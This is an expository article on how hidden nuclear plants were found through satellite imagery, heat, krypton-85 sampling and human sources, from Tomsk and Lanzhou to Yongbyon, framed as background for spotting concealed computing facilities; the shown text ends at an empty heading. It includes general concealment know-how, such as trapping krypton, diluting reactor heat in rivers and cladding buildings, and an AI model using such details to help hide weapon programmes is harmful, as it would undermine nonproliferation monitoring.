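# How hidden nuclear facilities were found: satellite images, heat and effluents compared with human sources, and what this suggests about concealed computation

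## What a secret nuclear programme has to build, and how outsiders can notice it

A clandestine nuclear facility is a plant that makes or handles nuclear material and that its owner hides from other states and international inspectors. The Soviet Union and China built their first such plants in the early decades of the Cold War. Iraq, Iran and Syria later built theirs while they belonged to a treaty that opens nuclear work to inspection. Outsiders have found these plants through satellite pictures, heat, traces in the air, spies, defectors, intercepted messages and purchase records, but have sometimes missed them. Intelligence agencies chose which parts of that history to release, so published accounts of who found what can conflict. The history also bears on the newer question of whether outsiders would notice concealed computation, meaning large-scale computing in a facility whose existence,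 size or purpose its owner hides.

Outsiders mostly search for the plants that make weapon material. Making this material is the hardest stage of a weapon programme and usually the most expensive, according to *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), which the Office of Technology Assessment wrote for the US Congress. The later work leaves less to see. A state that accepted more danger to its workers could shape the parts and assemble a bomb in almost any large building, according to *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), an expert assessment by the US National Research Council.

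### Two routes to weapon material

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, and only uranium-235 can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 to between 2 and 5 percent for the most common power reactors and to about 90 percent for weapons. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them using the small difference in their weight.

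Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces, so a state that wants it has to make it. Operators load uranium into a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. They take out the used fuel, chop it up, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. This route requires a reactor and a chemical plant.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites under treaty, measures nuclear material in significant quantities: 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A significant quantity is roughly the amount at which a first weapon can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in manufacture (Moore 2025, *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*). People often mistake it for the minimum a bomb needs. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. If the IAEA did the same,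 it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be difficult on its budget.

### What each plant shows to the outside

A physical trace that people can observe from outside is a signature, and the types of plant differ enormously in theirs.

Gaseous diffusion is the oldest large-scale method of enrichment. Compressors push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more easily. Each pass improves the isotope ratio by a factor of at most 1.004, so the gas has to go through a very long chain of stages. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) puts the power demand at 10,000 watts per square metre of plant. The American diffusion plant at Oak Ridge was the largest industrial building in the world when it was built, and its builders chose Tennessee partly for the electricity, according to the research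 institute IEER (2005). Outsiders can notice such a plant by its size, power lines and waste heat.

Electromagnetic separation, which Iraq spent heavily on, uses large magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter atoms bend more sharply. It wastes energy, and it leaks more material than centrifuges do. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that a plant making ten bombs' worth of uranium a year might be detectable by its heat, but a smaller one might not.

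Gas centrifuge plants are hard to detect. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a tube at very high speed, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. Each machine raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5, so even an early design reaches weapon grade in 30 to 40 stages. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical plant uses 160 watts per square metre, about the same as a food-service building, and conclude that infrared imaging cannot pick it out. The National Research Council estimated that a plant producing ten significant quantities a year would need some 10,000 centrifuges, 10,000 square metres of floor and about 300 kilowatts, or 30 watts per square metre. For a small plant, *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* estimates 200 kilowatts over about 500 square metres, or 400 watts per square metre. These estimates differ more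 than tenfold, but even the highest is a twenty-fifth of the figure for diffusion. Little gas escapes, because most of the pipes run below atmospheric pressure. At close range, noise or radio emissions may reveal the machines.

A reactor for making plutonium is much harder to hide than a centrifuge plant. The National Research Council estimated that producing ten significant quantities a year takes a reactor of about 250 megawatts, and all of that heat has to go into a river or the air. This is more than 800 times the power that the centrifuge plant draws for the same number of significant quantities. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that infrared sensors should easily spot even a reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts, enough for at least one bomb a year, if it stood above ground and away from heavy industry. Warming a river by a tenth of a degree could be enough for detection. The National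 Research Council called plutonium production practically impossible to hide. But a reactor gives off heat only once it runs. During construction, outsiders have to rely on the building's shape and the works around it, and a builder can disguise both.

Reprocessing needs heavy radiation shielding and releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. A state might put the reprocessing plant underground, but it would still need a reactor to supply the spent fuel.

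Some traces can appear at any of these sites, such as earthworks and unexplained guards or military reinforcements around a factory. To make a large underground hall, builders usually dig a pit, put up the structure inside it and cover it over, which takes long enough for a satellite to photograph the open pit. Mines and ore mills are also easy to spot, and a programme of ten significant quantities a year would need 40 to 80 tons of natural uranium annually.

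### Kinds of evidence

Remote sensing means observing a place from a distance. Most of it is overhead imagery, the pictures that satellites and aircraft take in visible light, infrared or radar. Thermal infrared shows which buildings are warm, but not what warms them. The Office of Technology Assessment considered it most useful for following the start-up and shutdown of plants that analysts already knew. A recent commercial example fits that judgement, since the plant's location was already well known. SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) describes how the British company imaged a Cuban oil refinery on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced the first products refined there from domestic crude.

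In environmental sampling, inspectors wipe filter paper along a wall or the inside of a tank, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the dust. The result can show whether anyone has enriched uranium above a given level, or when someone separated plutonium. The National Research Council thought it highly likely that such samples would expose any significant enrichment or reprocessing at a suspect site. Detection is much less likely away from the site. A 1999 IAEA study estimated that a centrifuge plant making 25 kg of highly enriched uranium a year would release between 0.01 and 1 gram of it. The study considered a hypothetical network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East and counted only land near roads, power lines and towns, about 150,000 square kilometres. Even at the upper release figure, the network could reliably detect such a plant on only 2 percent of that land.

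Intercepted messages and purchase records can show a programme's dealings with the outside world. A centrifuge programme may need maraging steel, a very strong alloy, and electromagnetic separation needs large magnets, high-voltage power supplies and vacuum pumps. Orders for these goods can point to a programme long before anyone sees a building. Many of the goods also have innocent uses, so a suspicious order proves little by itself.

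Human intelligence is information from people such as agents, defectors, dissidents and workers who return from abroad. A production programme is more exposed to it than a hidden store of weapons is, because it employs many more people, any one of whom could leak information. South Africa's secret weapon programme reportedly employed 1,000 people in total, though never more than 300 at once, and the National Research Council doubted that even an experienced state could manage with fewer than several hundred. Documents and photographs stolen by agents are a separate category, because analysts can test them without having to trust the person who supplied them.

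### What commercial satellites can resolve

Until the late 1990s, sharp pictures from orbit came almost entirely from governments. Private firms now sell images in which one pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists the newest six satellites of the American company Vantor at 34 centimetres when they look straight down, slightly coarser than the "30-centimetre class" label suggests. Vantor's satellites can pass over the same area up to 15 times a day, according to Via Satellite's *Vantor Introduces New Satellite Classes for High Resolution Imaging, Frequent Revisits* (2026), and the company plans a 20-centimetre class for 2029 at the earliest.

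Coarser images cover far more ground. The firm Planet photographs the world's land every day at 3 to 5 metres, which is enough to notice new construction, and other firms sell radar images that work through cloud and darkness. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) notes in *商用衛星解析度達30公分 空軍基地機密無所遁形* that nobody sells continuous live coverage, since satellites take pictures as they pass. SatVu's HotSat-2 offers heat images at a resolution of 3.5 metres by day and night (SatNews, June 2026). Analysts can also study older images, because Vantor's archive begins in 1999 (NASA, *Vantor Archive Imagery Added to Satellite Data Explorer*, 2026). However, access depends on politics. In April 2026 Planet withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zones at the request of the US government.

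Sharper images would not make a centrifuge plant easier to identify. A building of 500 square metres fills about 5,500 pixels of an image with 30-centimetre resolution, and about 40 pixels of a HotSat-2 image. An analyst would see the building but would still have trouble telling it apart from others of that size.

### Knowing where to look

The National Research Council said the main problem in discovering undeclared stocks of weapons and weapon material was knowing where to look. It reasoned that a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons, and that detectors pick up their radiation only within about 100 metres, or less if the owner shields the weapons. It thought the surest way to find such a store was to hear of it from someone who knew about it.

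How far this applies to production depends on the plant. A diffusion plant or a large working reactor stands out from its surroundings, so a patient search from above has a fair chance of finding it. A centrifuge plant is much more like a hidden store. Wood and colleagues consider it impractical to detect one at an unknown location, because its emissions fade out within a few kilometres. For the same reason, *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* says that satellite images can help only after other information has given the rough location.

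Once someone names a suspected site, satellite images can be powerful evidence that it is innocent as well as that it is nuclear. In *Commercial Satellite Imagery*, Lewis describes a former IAEA official's claim in 2009 that Syria was building a centrifuge plant at a particular site. Independent analysts bought an image of the site, matched the building to photographs online and showed that it was a textile factory that East German engineers had built in the early 1980s. The claim was a false alarm, in which someone judges an innocent site to be nuclear. The opposite error is a miss, in which outsiders fail to notice or understand a nuclear site. Lewis also examined Matiran, an Iranian site that accusers described as an underground centrifuge plant. Images from 2004 to 2008, when it was supposedly built, showed no digging, ventilation structures or electrical substation, though he noted that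 this did not conclusively disprove the charge.

### Four steps, and four answers to "who found it?"

Discovering a facility takes up to four steps. The cue is the first evidence that makes analysts look for a facility or examine a particular place. Location is finding where the facility is, identification is working out what it is for, and confirmation is establishing this conclusively, usually by inspection.

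In an invented case, a customs officer notices that a maker of dairy equipment has ordered maraging steel and reports it, which provides the cue. An intelligence service taps the firm's phones and hears its drivers mention a small town. Image analysts search old pictures of the town and find a hall that appeared within a single year, behind a guarded fence. This gives them the location, but they mistake the hall for a munitions works. Two years later, an engineer leaves the country and describes the rows of centrifuges inside, which identifies the plant. Inspectors then demand entry, swab the walls and find particles of highly enriched uranium.

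The customs officer, eavesdroppers, image analysts, engineer and inspectors all have a claim to having found the hall. Without the customs officer, nobody would have had a reason to study that town, and without the engineer, the hall would have stayed in the files as a munitions works. A newspaper that prints the satellite picture will probably still credit the satellite. Real cases are less orderly. A defector may supply the cue and the identification in one conversation, and some searches never reach confirmation.

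### What states must declare

Confirmation depends on a right to enter, which for most countries comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Member states without nuclear weapons must place all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts, seals, cameras and regular inspections. It is meant to detect in time if a state diverts a significant quantity from peaceful use. These states must also give the agency design information on their facilities, starting with preliminary details as soon as they decide to build a new one. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, India, Israel and Pakistan have safeguards only on specified items, and the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states have them on selected facilities under voluntary agreements.

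The inspection system developed around declared sites. The Office of Technology Assessment said in 1993 that the treaty gave inspectors no "hunting license" to check that undeclared facilities did not exist. The IAEA could request a special inspection if it had grounds for one, but it had never carried one out at an undeclared site outside Iraq, and North Korea refused the first such request in early 1993. States later agreed to wider powers in response to what inspectors had found in Iraq. Even under those powers, the agency must give its reasons when it asks to enter a suspect site, so it first needs a location and a reason to suspect it.

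## Soviet and Chinese production plants: power lines, heat and steam

In the 1950s no treaty gave inspectors access to Soviet nuclear plants, so American analysts had to find them and estimate their output from outside. The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, took its best pictures in a strip only five miles wide. Henry Lowenhaupt, who chose nuclear targets for the CIA's flights of August 1957, explains in *Mission to Birch Woods* that the agency wanted flights over Siberia because it knew so little about what went on there, but a pilot was unlikely to photograph a plant unless someone already knew where it was.

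### The secret site near Tomsk

His main target was a secret site near Tomsk, a city in central Siberia. It lay at the limit of the U-2's range, so the pilot could not spend time searching. The Soviet government had closed Tomsk to foreigners in January 1952. By 1957 the evidence about the site consisted of a fur hat and three interviews with Germans who had returned from the Soviet Union.

The first man, a blacksmith, said people in Tomsk joked that "Atomsk" would be a better name for the town. He had heard of a secret underground plant but knew of nothing clearly atomic. The second described a prohibited area north of the city with trains running into it, but his interrogator noted that he had a very poor memory and seemed to be mentally ill. The third was a tailor who had worked as a prisoner of war in a small factory about twelve kilometres north of Tomsk. He said that some 12,000 convicts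 had passed through the baths of the local prison camp within eight days in the spring of 1949 and gone to work in a fenced area near his factory. He fitted uniforms for officers of the construction staff, and his supervisor told him that the fenced area would be an atomic energy plant.

A CIA officer had obtained the hat in 1956 from an ethnic German who had recently lived in Tomsk. American laboratories found 50 parts per billion of uranium on its outer surface, with a slightly higher proportion of uranium-235 than natural uranium has. They found no uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so the uranium had not been through a reactor, and it had not come from bomb fallout. Lowenhaupt concluded that the site was an enrichment plant and centred the target on the tailor's fenced area.

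A U-2 photographed the site on 21 August 1957 and confirmed the location the tailor had given. The complex covered about 40 square miles. It had a power station of some 400 megawatts and four working gaseous diffusion buildings, with a fifth under construction. It also had reactors and an unfinished plant for separating plutonium, which Lowenhaupt had judged unlikely from the evidence. Tests of the hat had found no plutonium, but the separation plant had not yet started operating, so it could not have left any there.

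Rumours prompted the search, the tailor gave the location, and the hat and the photographs together identified the plant. To estimate how much material the plant had made, analysts also needed to know when each part had started work, which the photographs could not show. In 1958, a defector who had served there as a soldier in a construction brigade provided many of the dates.

On another flight that month, cloud hid the site near Krasnoyarsk where the Soviets were building a plutonium works inside a mountain. A defector had reported trainloads of mining equipment there and wrongly inferred that the Soviets were mining uranium. Another U-2 photographed a modern town of 20,000 people on Lake Balkhash that analysts had not known about, and it turned out to be the headquarters of an antimissile test range. Overhead imagery could therefore find a large unknown site by luck.

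Oleg Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, judges that long-range technical systems were the best American sources on the Soviet programme. He notes that by 1965 US intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced weapon material. For Tomsk, at least, a human source deserves part of the credit, because the site was photographed only after a tailor had said where to look.

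### Estimating output from electricity

Lowenhaupt explains in *The Decryption of a Picture* that the amount of material a plant makes is directly proportional to the power it consumes. Analysts could therefore estimate output without seeing inside if they knew the power supply and had a similar plant for comparison. The diffusion buildings at Tomsk were about one-sixth the size of those at Oak Ridge, which drew about 2,000 megawatts. If power use was proportional to size, Tomsk needed roughly 330 megawatts, which its own power station could supply.

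Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had once controlled the electricity network around Boston, traced the power lines supplying Soviet atomic plants in the Urals. In July 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room for the region's power grid, with a diagram of the network on the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, but Reeves recognised one hydroelectric station from the layout of its transmission lines, which he had seen in a Soviet trade journal, and traced the network outwards from there. Large substations that no city needed probably served atomic sites. A Soviet anniversary book mentioned a 102-mile line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura to Sverdlovsk, but when Reeves measured 102 miles on the map he reached only Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a diffusion plant. He also used about a hundred items from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned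 prisoners, and pictures from camera balloons that had drifted across the country.

In April 1959 he estimated the supply to the Verkh Neyvinsk plant at 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 percent. U-2 photographs taken that July showed that his estimate was only about 10 percent too high. *Electric Power in the Ural Region, USSR*, a later CIA study, estimated the region's total capacity at about 6,500 megawatts, despite heavy cloud over much of the area in satellite pictures. The plant was taking the equivalent of a seventh of that capacity.

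In 1965 American analysts had reasonably accurate figures for the electricity going into Soviet diffusion plants, but according to Bukharin they were very unsure how efficiently the plants used it. They therefore could not determine the plants' output from the power supply alone.

Reactors posed a similar problem. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt describes how analysts worked out the power of a reactor at Tomsk from a film the Soviet delegation showed at a 1958 conference in Geneva. They matched its turbines to drawings in Soviet journals and found that it generated 100 megawatts of electricity. Its cooling towers removed another 600 megawatts as heat, for a total of 700. But U-2 photographs showed a channel for discharging hot water. If the operators used it, the reactor could run at 1,700 megawatts and make far more plutonium without releasing more steam from the towers.

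### Lanzhou and Jinkouhe

China began building its first diffusion plant, at Lanzhou, with Soviet help, which ended by mid-1960. US analysts misjudged the plant even though they could compare it with the Soviet plants they had studied. In *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), the US intelligence community judged that the main building had at most half the floor area needed to make weapon-grade uranium. The power supply also looked unready, with only two of a probable 38 transformers in place. The analysts concluded that Lanzhou could produce weapon-grade uranium in 1966 at the earliest, and more likely in 1968 or 1969.

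The Lanzhou plant began operating in January 1964, according to Hui Zhang, who has studied the history of Chinese enrichment. That October, China tested its first bomb, which used uranium-235 rather than the plutonium American analysts had expected. Even after the test, the analysts thought that Lanzhou had probably only partly enriched the uranium and that an electromagnetic plant had finished the enrichment.

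The same 1963 estimate appears to contain a false alarm. Analysts believed they had found a plutonium reactor of about 30 megawatts at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, partly because of the elaborate security at the site. *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors* (Zhang and von Hippel, 2000) lists China's production reactors at Jiuquan and Guangyuan, and none at Baotou.

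An early mistake in measuring the main hall at Lanzhou made estimates of Chinese enrichment uncertain for decades, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Historical Note on the Jinkouhe Gaseous Diffusion Plant*. The plants' electricity supply offered a separate check. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that American satellites photographed the transformers at Chinese plants at an angle so that analysts could estimate how much power the plants used and how much material they produced.

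Jinkouhe, China's second diffusion plant, lies in a gorge that is usually under cloud. Analysts' last good satellite picture dated from August 1968 and showed an electrical substation, support buildings and the foundations of two halls. American attempts to photograph the site again by satellite in 1969, 1970 and 1971 failed. In 1972 the Pentagon's intelligence agency expected the plant to be fully operational by late 1974, and a 1974 estimate put the date at 1975. The plant had started in 1970. Analysts knew its location and purpose but were still wrong by four or five years because they were projecting from pictures of a construction site.

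### How heat and steam show from orbit

Bukharin quotes a November 1945 letter in which Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb project, warned that cooling towers at the first plutonium works would produce large amounts of steam, especially in winter, and give the plant away. He wanted to build beside Lake Kyzyltash in the Urals, whose water could carry off the heat without towers. He dismissed the objection that enemy aircraft could navigate by the lake, because the area had so many lakes of similar shape. Building there solved the steam problem, but American Landsat satellites, which map the Earth's surface for civilian use, still detected the heat. In 1987 and 1993 they recorded a plume of warm water along the lake's eastern edge, up to 10 and 15 degrees Celsius above the rest of the lake.

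Zhang and von Hippel assembled those images to test whether civilian satellites could confirm that known plants had shut down. They combined Landsat heat images with declassified spy-satellite photographs and early commercial pictures that showed details about a metre across.

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm surfaces give off. This radiation has wavelengths about 20 times longer than visible light, so the camera needs an aperture about 20 times wider to record the same detail. Civilian thermal images of the time were therefore coarse. A pixel was 120 metres across on Landsat-5, 60 metres on Landsat-7 and 90 metres on ASTER, an American-Japanese instrument launched in 1999. The two Landsats could distinguish temperature differences of 0.5 to 1 degree, and ASTER could distinguish differences of 0.2 degrees.

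When a warm object is smaller than a pixel, the camera averages it with the cooler ground around it:

rise in the pixel's temperature ≈ (area of the object ÷ area of the pixel) × (temperature of the object − temperature of the ground)

Zhang and von Hippel apply this to a reactor cooling tower at Tomsk. The tower's opening covers about 700 square metres, and on a mild day the air leaves it about 14.5 degrees warmer than the surroundings. The tower raises the average temperature of a 14,400-square-metre Landsat-5 pixel by 0.7 degrees, which is at the limit of detection. It raises the average in an ASTER pixel by about 1.25 degrees, six times ASTER's detection limit.

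Ordinary pictures can work better for cooling towers, because the moist air condenses into a visible plume. A spy-satellite photograph of Tomsk from 1971 shows vapour in and above the towers of two reactors. The smaller reactor, which started in September 1958, had a power of 1,200 megawatts, between Lowenhaupt's two figures. With the air at 20 degrees and 80 percent humidity, the plume from such a tower would stretch 50 to 500 metres, depending on how still the air was. Dry air shortens the plume, which makes Israel's desert reactor at Dimona difficult to monitor this way. An operator could also mix outside air into the tower until the plume vanished, but would usually lose much of the cooling. Snow looks just like vapour in visible and near-infrared light, but at slightly longer infrared wavelengths, around 1.6 and 2.2 micrometres, snow looks dark while vapour stays bright.

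Plants without towers usually warm a pond, lake or river. Landsat images show warm water in Chernobyl's cooling pond days before the accident of April 1986 and none days after it. A big river can hide much more heat than a pond. To carry away 1,000 megawatts, a plant might release 16 cubic metres of water a second at 15 degrees above the river's temperature. If the plant released this water through a long perforated pipe in deep water, the river would need a flow of 1,200 cubic metres a second to dilute the heat below what ASTER can detect. The Yenisei at Krasnoyarsk carries several thousand, so with perfect mixing it might have hidden the heat of all three underground reactors there. A 30-megawatt reactor can make one significant quantity of plutonium a year, and by the same arithmetic it would need only 36 cubic metres a second, which many rivers carry.

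This is hard to reconcile with the Office of Technology Assessment's view that infrared sensors should easily spot a reactor of 40 to 50 megawatts. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, tried a similar test on a 60-megawatt research reactor at Brookhaven, New York, comparing Landsat-5 images from a day when it was running and a day when it was not. The images showed no convincing difference. Landsat-5 was poorly suited to the task, but the claim was clearly too strong for the civilian satellites of its day.

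Roof heat reveals only the largest enrichment plants. The three main buildings of the American diffusion plant at Portsmouth, Ohio, stood out in a Landsat-5 heat image from March 1994 but were fainter in one from February 1991, probably because of a strong winter wind. Lanzhou did not show up in 1989, either because it was idle or because its hall, 60 metres wide, was too narrow for the 120-metre pixels. Images of two large centrifuge plants, at Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, also showed no convincing signal. Zhang and von Hippel concluded that existing civilian satellites could not monitor a small centrifuge plant such as Pakistan's at Kahuta.

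### Diffusion and centrifuges compared

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units (SWU), which express how much separation a plant does, whatever method it uses. Producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 208 SWU, so the 25 kilograms in one significant quantity take about 5,200. The table applies Zhang and von Hippel's figures for electricity use to a plant that makes this amount each year.

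| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,300–3,000 kWh | 100–300 kWh |
| Electricity per year for 5,200 SWU | 12–15.6 million kWh | 0.5–1.6 million kWh |
| Average power | 1.4–1.8 megawatts | 60–180 kilowatts |
| Heat per square metre of building | 2,400–2,600 watts | 150–460 watts |

The heat figures for diffusion plants come from Lanzhou and Portsmouth, and are about a quarter of the 10,000 watts that Wood and colleagues give. The centrifuge figures are an estimate for Almelo. An average American office building uses about 70 watts per square metre, so a centrifuge hall gives off more heat per square metre than an office but far less than a diffusion hall.

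Even 1.8 megawatts would be easy to miss, but diffusion plants generally produced much more than one weapon's worth of uranium a year. Lanzhou eventually reached about 300,000 SWU a year, enough for nearly 60 significant quantities, and needed about 86 megawatts. Centrifuges could do the same work with 3 to 10 megawatts. A small centrifuge plant also gives off much less heat and needs no cooling towers, so there is no steam to see, and a state can build it inside a mountain, as Iran did at Fordow. A large data centre turns almost all its electricity into heat, so its heat output is closer to that of a diffusion plant.

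The Soviet Union switched from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges without American analysts noticing. Bukharin dates its pilot centrifuge plant to 1957, at the same Verkh Neyvinsk site whose electricity supply Reeves later worked out. A full industrial plant was running there by 1964. In a July 1964 estimate, US intelligence judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely because the Soviet diffusion complex was so large. The analysts were watching the right site, but they could attribute everything they saw to the large diffusion halls. Inferring output from electricity use would also have misled them, because anyone who assumed diffusion would have underestimated a centrifuge plant's output about tenfold.

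### Heat at a site everyone knows

Thermal cameras have improved a great deal since 2000. Zhang and von Hippel put the Kahuta centrifuge hall at 650 to 1,100 square metres. That is far smaller than one Landsat-5 thermal pixel, but the hall would now fill 50 or more pixels in a HotSat-2 image.

Most published thermal work concerns Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, whose location has been public for decades. It has a small research reactor, a reprocessing plant, a centrifuge plant and two larger reactors, which are the easiest to follow. Beyond Parallel's *Thermal Imagery Analysis of Continued Activity at Yongbyon*, from a project of the American think tank CSIS, describes Landsat images from early 2022 in which warm water from the older of the larger reactors had thawed a half-circle in the frozen river. This showed that the reactor was running. The same images suggested that people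 were using the reprocessing and centrifuge plants, but not that the plants were operating. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) reports heat from both of the larger reactors in its sharper images from late 2023. Before such images were available, observers relied on hints such as melting snow on a roof.

Longer observation has revealed little more about the reprocessing and centrifuge plants. Beyond Parallel's *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery* used a series of 29 Landsat images and found that the plants' heat only occasionally matched known periods of operation. It warns against judging from heat alone whether a plant is running.

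Cooling water flowing from a reactor shows that the reactor is giving off heat, but not whether it is in a test run or regular production. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports that water flowed from the newer reactor in June and July 2025, had stopped in September and October, and was flowing again on 13 November. The analysts inferred that the reactor was probably still in testing. Burkhard and Bridges's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (2025) reports that the head of the IAEA described the same reactor that November as in stable operation until early August and probably shut down since.

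Owners can also insulate a building. Daily NK's *North Korea installs thermal cladding at Yongbyon reactor* reports that a Landsat image from 3 November, taken after renovation work on the older reactor in mid-2025, showed the reactor building at 3 to 4 degrees, cooler than its surroundings. In *Mystery at Yongbyon*, Chung thinks cladding is the most likely cause but can't tell whether North Korea wanted to save heat or hinder satellite monitoring. The reactor still released most of its heat through coolant discharged into the river, and the warm coolant there showed that it was running.

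Heat was not the first clue to an unknown plant in any of these cases. Lanzhou comes closest. Infrared flights after China's first test confirmed that the plant was working, according to *Lanzhou uranium enrichment plant*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, but American analysts had been studying photographs of the building since 1959. That fits the Office of Technology Assessment's view that heat is most useful for following plants analysts already know. Secret files could still contain an exception. American spy satellites reportedly carried far sharper thermal cameras than civilian ones in the 1990s. The CIA also blacked out the findings when it released its report on a January 1965 U-2 flight over Lanzhou, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Documents tell of US aerial spying around the world* (2002).

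## Krypton-85 and secret plutonium separation

Heat and steam can show that a reactor is running, but they reveal little about the plant that separates its plutonium. In 1977 D. E. Ferguson of Oak Ridge National Laboratory outlined a "quick and simple" reprocessing plant that a state could fit inside an existing winery, dairy or oil-processing works. *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing* (Schoeppner, 2018), a report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, says such a plant could take as little as four to six months to build. Its workers might receive high radiation doses, but it could separate 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, in about a week. From above it would look like any other factory, but its operators would still have to open used reactor fuel, which releases krypton-85.

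### Why the gas escapes

About 3 of every 1,000 fissions produce an atom of krypton-85, according to *Krypton-85 in the atmosphere* (Korsakov and Tertyshnik, 2013). A reactor that makes plutonium therefore also produces krypton-85 in its fuel. The gas stays inside the metal cladding until workers remove or chop up the cladding and dissolve the fuel in acid. Fission produces other radioactive gases, but most decay while the fuel cools. After 150 days of cooling, krypton-85 accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the radioactivity in the noble gases that reprocessing releases, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Its half-life is about 10.7 years, so it would take decades to decay.

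A becquerel (Bq) is one radioactive decay per second, and a terabecquerel (TBq) is a trillion becquerels. Fuel containing 8 kg of weapon-grade plutonium also contains about 7.5 grams of krypton-85, with a radioactivity of about 110 TBq, or roughly 14 TBq per kilogram of plutonium. Power-reactor fuel usually stays in the reactor longer and contains at least 32 TBq per kilogram of plutonium when it comes out. Separating weapon-grade plutonium therefore releases less krypton-85 per kilogram than separating plutonium from power-reactor fuel.

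Krypton is a noble gas, so it hardly reacts with anything. Filters that stop nearly all the plutonium and caesium let krypton through, and rain does not wash it out of the air. An operator could trap 99 to 99.9 percent of it by cooling the waste gas until the krypton separates from the air, but ozone can build up in the cold equipment and explode. Activated charcoal also traps krypton, but it can catch fire when heated to recover the gas. Xenon, which is about ten times as plentiful in the waste gas, takes up much of the space in either kind of trap.

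American and Japanese plants have tried the cooling method, but Schoeppner knows of no plant that routinely traps krypton. This is weak evidence about what a secret plant would do, because civil operators have no reason to pay for traps. Regulators do not require them, and the gas gives people nearby only a small dose. A state hiding a weapon programme would have a much stronger motive. A trap that caught 99 percent of the krypton would make a plant separating 8 kg of plutonium a week look like one separating 80 grams a week.

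### From the stack to the laboratory

Krypton-85 leaves the stack in a narrow plume. Within a day or two it mixes through the lowest layer of the atmosphere, which is a few hundred metres to 2 kilometres deep. Winds carry it around the world in a few weeks, but it takes about a year to spread between the hemispheres. Only radioactive decay removes it, so releases from past decades have built up into a worldwide background. In 2006 this was about 1.5 Bq per cubic metre of air in the Northern Hemisphere and 1.3 in the Southern (Schoeppner, Glaser and Walker, 2015, *Detecting clandestine plutonium separation activities with krypton-85*).

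Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection has measured krypton-85 since 1973. Its equipment collects about 10 cubic metres of air over a week, removes the water vapour and carbon dioxide, and passes the rest through charcoal cooled by liquid nitrogen. The krypton sticks to the cold charcoal and comes off when the charcoal warms. This yields about 5 millilitres of krypton, according to *Modelling 85Kr datasets with python for applications in tracer hydrology*. A laboratory in Freiburg then purifies the gas and counts its decays, with an error of about 3 percent.

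A newer method uses lasers to trap and count individual krypton-85 atoms. A decay counter registers only the few atoms that decay while it is running, so it needs far more air. Schoeppner expects the laser method to need one or two litres of air, which a drone could carry, and three to four hours per sample. The method is already very sensitive. *High-precision 81Kr dating overcomes radiocarbon limits in Late Pleistocene groundwater* (2026) reports using it on krypton from before the nuclear age and measuring a krypton-85 content of 0.72 percent of the modern level. Greater sensitivity does not, however, let an analyst identify which plant an atom came from.

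### Estimating Soviet plutonium from the air

When the Cold War began, there was almost no background krypton-85 in the air. According to the chemist Turkevich and colleagues, a litre of pure krypton produced fewer than 5 decays a minute in the mid-1940s and about 100 by the late 1940s. Nearly all of the increase came from dissolving reactor fuel.

The United States and Britain used krypton-85 to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated. In a 1949 American trial called Operation Bluenose, the Hanford plutonium works released the gas to test the method on a known source. British Canberra aircraft later flew secret missions over Soviet territory, usually at more than 6 kilometres, and pumped air into pressure bottles for laboratories in Britain to analyse. Krypton takes about a week to rise that high, and by then the plumes of individual plants have blended. The joint programme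 ended in 1958, but British aircraft and American U-2s kept collecting samples well into the 1960s. The United States also placed sampling equipment at its consulates.

The estimate rests on a subtraction:

Soviet plutonium ≈ (all krypton-85 released so far − krypton-85 from other countries' plants) ÷ krypton-85 released per kilogram of plutonium

Analysts work out the first term from the concentration in the air, adding back what has decayed. In the 1980s Frank von Hippel, David Albright and Barbara Levi estimated the total Soviet stockpile this way, using only published measurements.

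The method doesn't require knowing where the plants are, but it can't locate them either, so it could not have led anyone to Tomsk or to the mountain near Krasnoyarsk. It also wouldn't reveal a small producer today. Separating a tonne of weapon-grade plutonium releases about 14,000 TBq of krypton-85. That is about 0.25 percent of the roughly 5.5 million TBq now in the atmosphere, less than a tenth of the laboratory's 3 percent error.

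### Field tests at Karlsruhe and Tokai

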